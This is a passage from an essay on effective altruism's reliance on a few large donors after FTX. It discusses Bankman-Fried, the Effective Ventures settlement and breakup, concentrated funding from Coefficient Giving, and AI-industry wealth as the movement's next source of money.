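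In 2022, MacAskill put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was about to buy Twitter, as a possible investor of up to $15 billion, about a third of the $46 billion that people had then pledged to the movement's causes. The investment did not go ahead. *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA* asks what analysis could have shown this to be the best use of several billion dollars. Someone on the forum replied that twenty smart advisers can be better than a community-wide debate, which is often true, but a donor can ignore those advisers.

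Defenders of big donors say the worry is out of proportion. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism* reports the blogger Scott Alexander's side of the argument, with figures for 2024. The top 50 American donors gave $16 billion that year, while the federal government spent almost $7 trillion, over 400 times as much. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks billionaires' donations rival government spending, but it is less convincing for the small fields effective altruists look for, because they choose causes partly for being neglected. GiveWell is paying for most of the DRC's net campaigns, and a few million dollars can be most of the budget for an obscure research topic.

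Another reply is that the objection also applies to gifts few people would call domination. Carol Sue Snowden, the librarian who left $1 million to her city's library and schools, also answered to nobody. A republican can answer that scale matters, since the library could have refused her money and carried on, but a clinic or research group that gets most of its income from one foundation can't easily refuse it.

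Effective altruism's methods do restrain donors to some degree. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published a month before the bankruptcy, quotes the philanthropy writer David Callahan calling the movement an overdue counterweight to inefficient elite giving. GiveWell publishes its calculations, so outsiders can find and report errors. The same article points out, though, that tax law encourages the very rich to set up charities they control, at the expense of public revenue and accountability. Publishing a model lets people criticise a decision, but it doesn't give them a vote on it. Grants are also harder to criticise when they rest on a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

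Effective altruism's organisations had no say in running FTX, and the movement's defenders are right to point this out when critics blame those organisations for the fraud. But the same fact counts against the movement on the question of power, because its organisations had built their plans around a man whose conduct they couldn't influence, and they could only issue statements when FTX collapsed.

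### What has changed since 2022

The clearest reforms are in how the charities are organised. Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. It also decided to break itself up, so that groups like 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can would become independent of one another. This should stop one scandal from endangering them all, but it doesn't give anyone more control over donors.

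Funding has become more concentrated in at least one important area. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving allocated to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 is more than twice what GiveWell directed from all its donors in 2025. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's fortune is very different from Bankman-Fried's, and the money goes to programmes with unusually good evidence. Still, if the couple changed their minds, no other donor could easily replace their funding.

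AI is likely to be the next large source of money. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile article, says that six grant-makers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025 and that the founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that newly rich AI staff will turn to a small group of advisers and grant-makers, such as Longview, which the Future Fund had supported, and Coefficient Giving.

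Relying on several founders and many employees for funding is safer than relying on one man, but their fortunes all depend on the value of the same company, as Bankman-Fried's did on FTX and Alameda. Sven Rone's worry about conflicts with the movement's mission applies here too, since some of the groups that scrutinise AI companies could come to depend on money from one of them.

Pledges by ordinary earners are the obvious alternative to relying on a few big donors. Shortform's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* summarises a March 2026 conversation in which MacAskill and Harris discussed the success of the pledge to give 10% of income. Pledges spread the decisions among many people, but they can't yet replace the big donors' money. If 10,000 people each gave a tenth of an $80,000 salary, they would raise $80 million a year, or 8% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations.

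At least one member thinks old habits are returning. The Future Fund had given chosen individuals, called regrantors, budgets to hand out on their own judgement. In November 2026, Young (2026) wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting* that it felt like 2022 again, and asked people to name the mistakes and harmful grants of that period so that funders could avoid repeating them. The post had drawn only a handful of comments. In one, Austin Chen suggested that the AI safety community needs something like a court to judge allegations against its members. Such a court could ban a badly behaved grantee from events, but it would have little power over the donor who funds those events.
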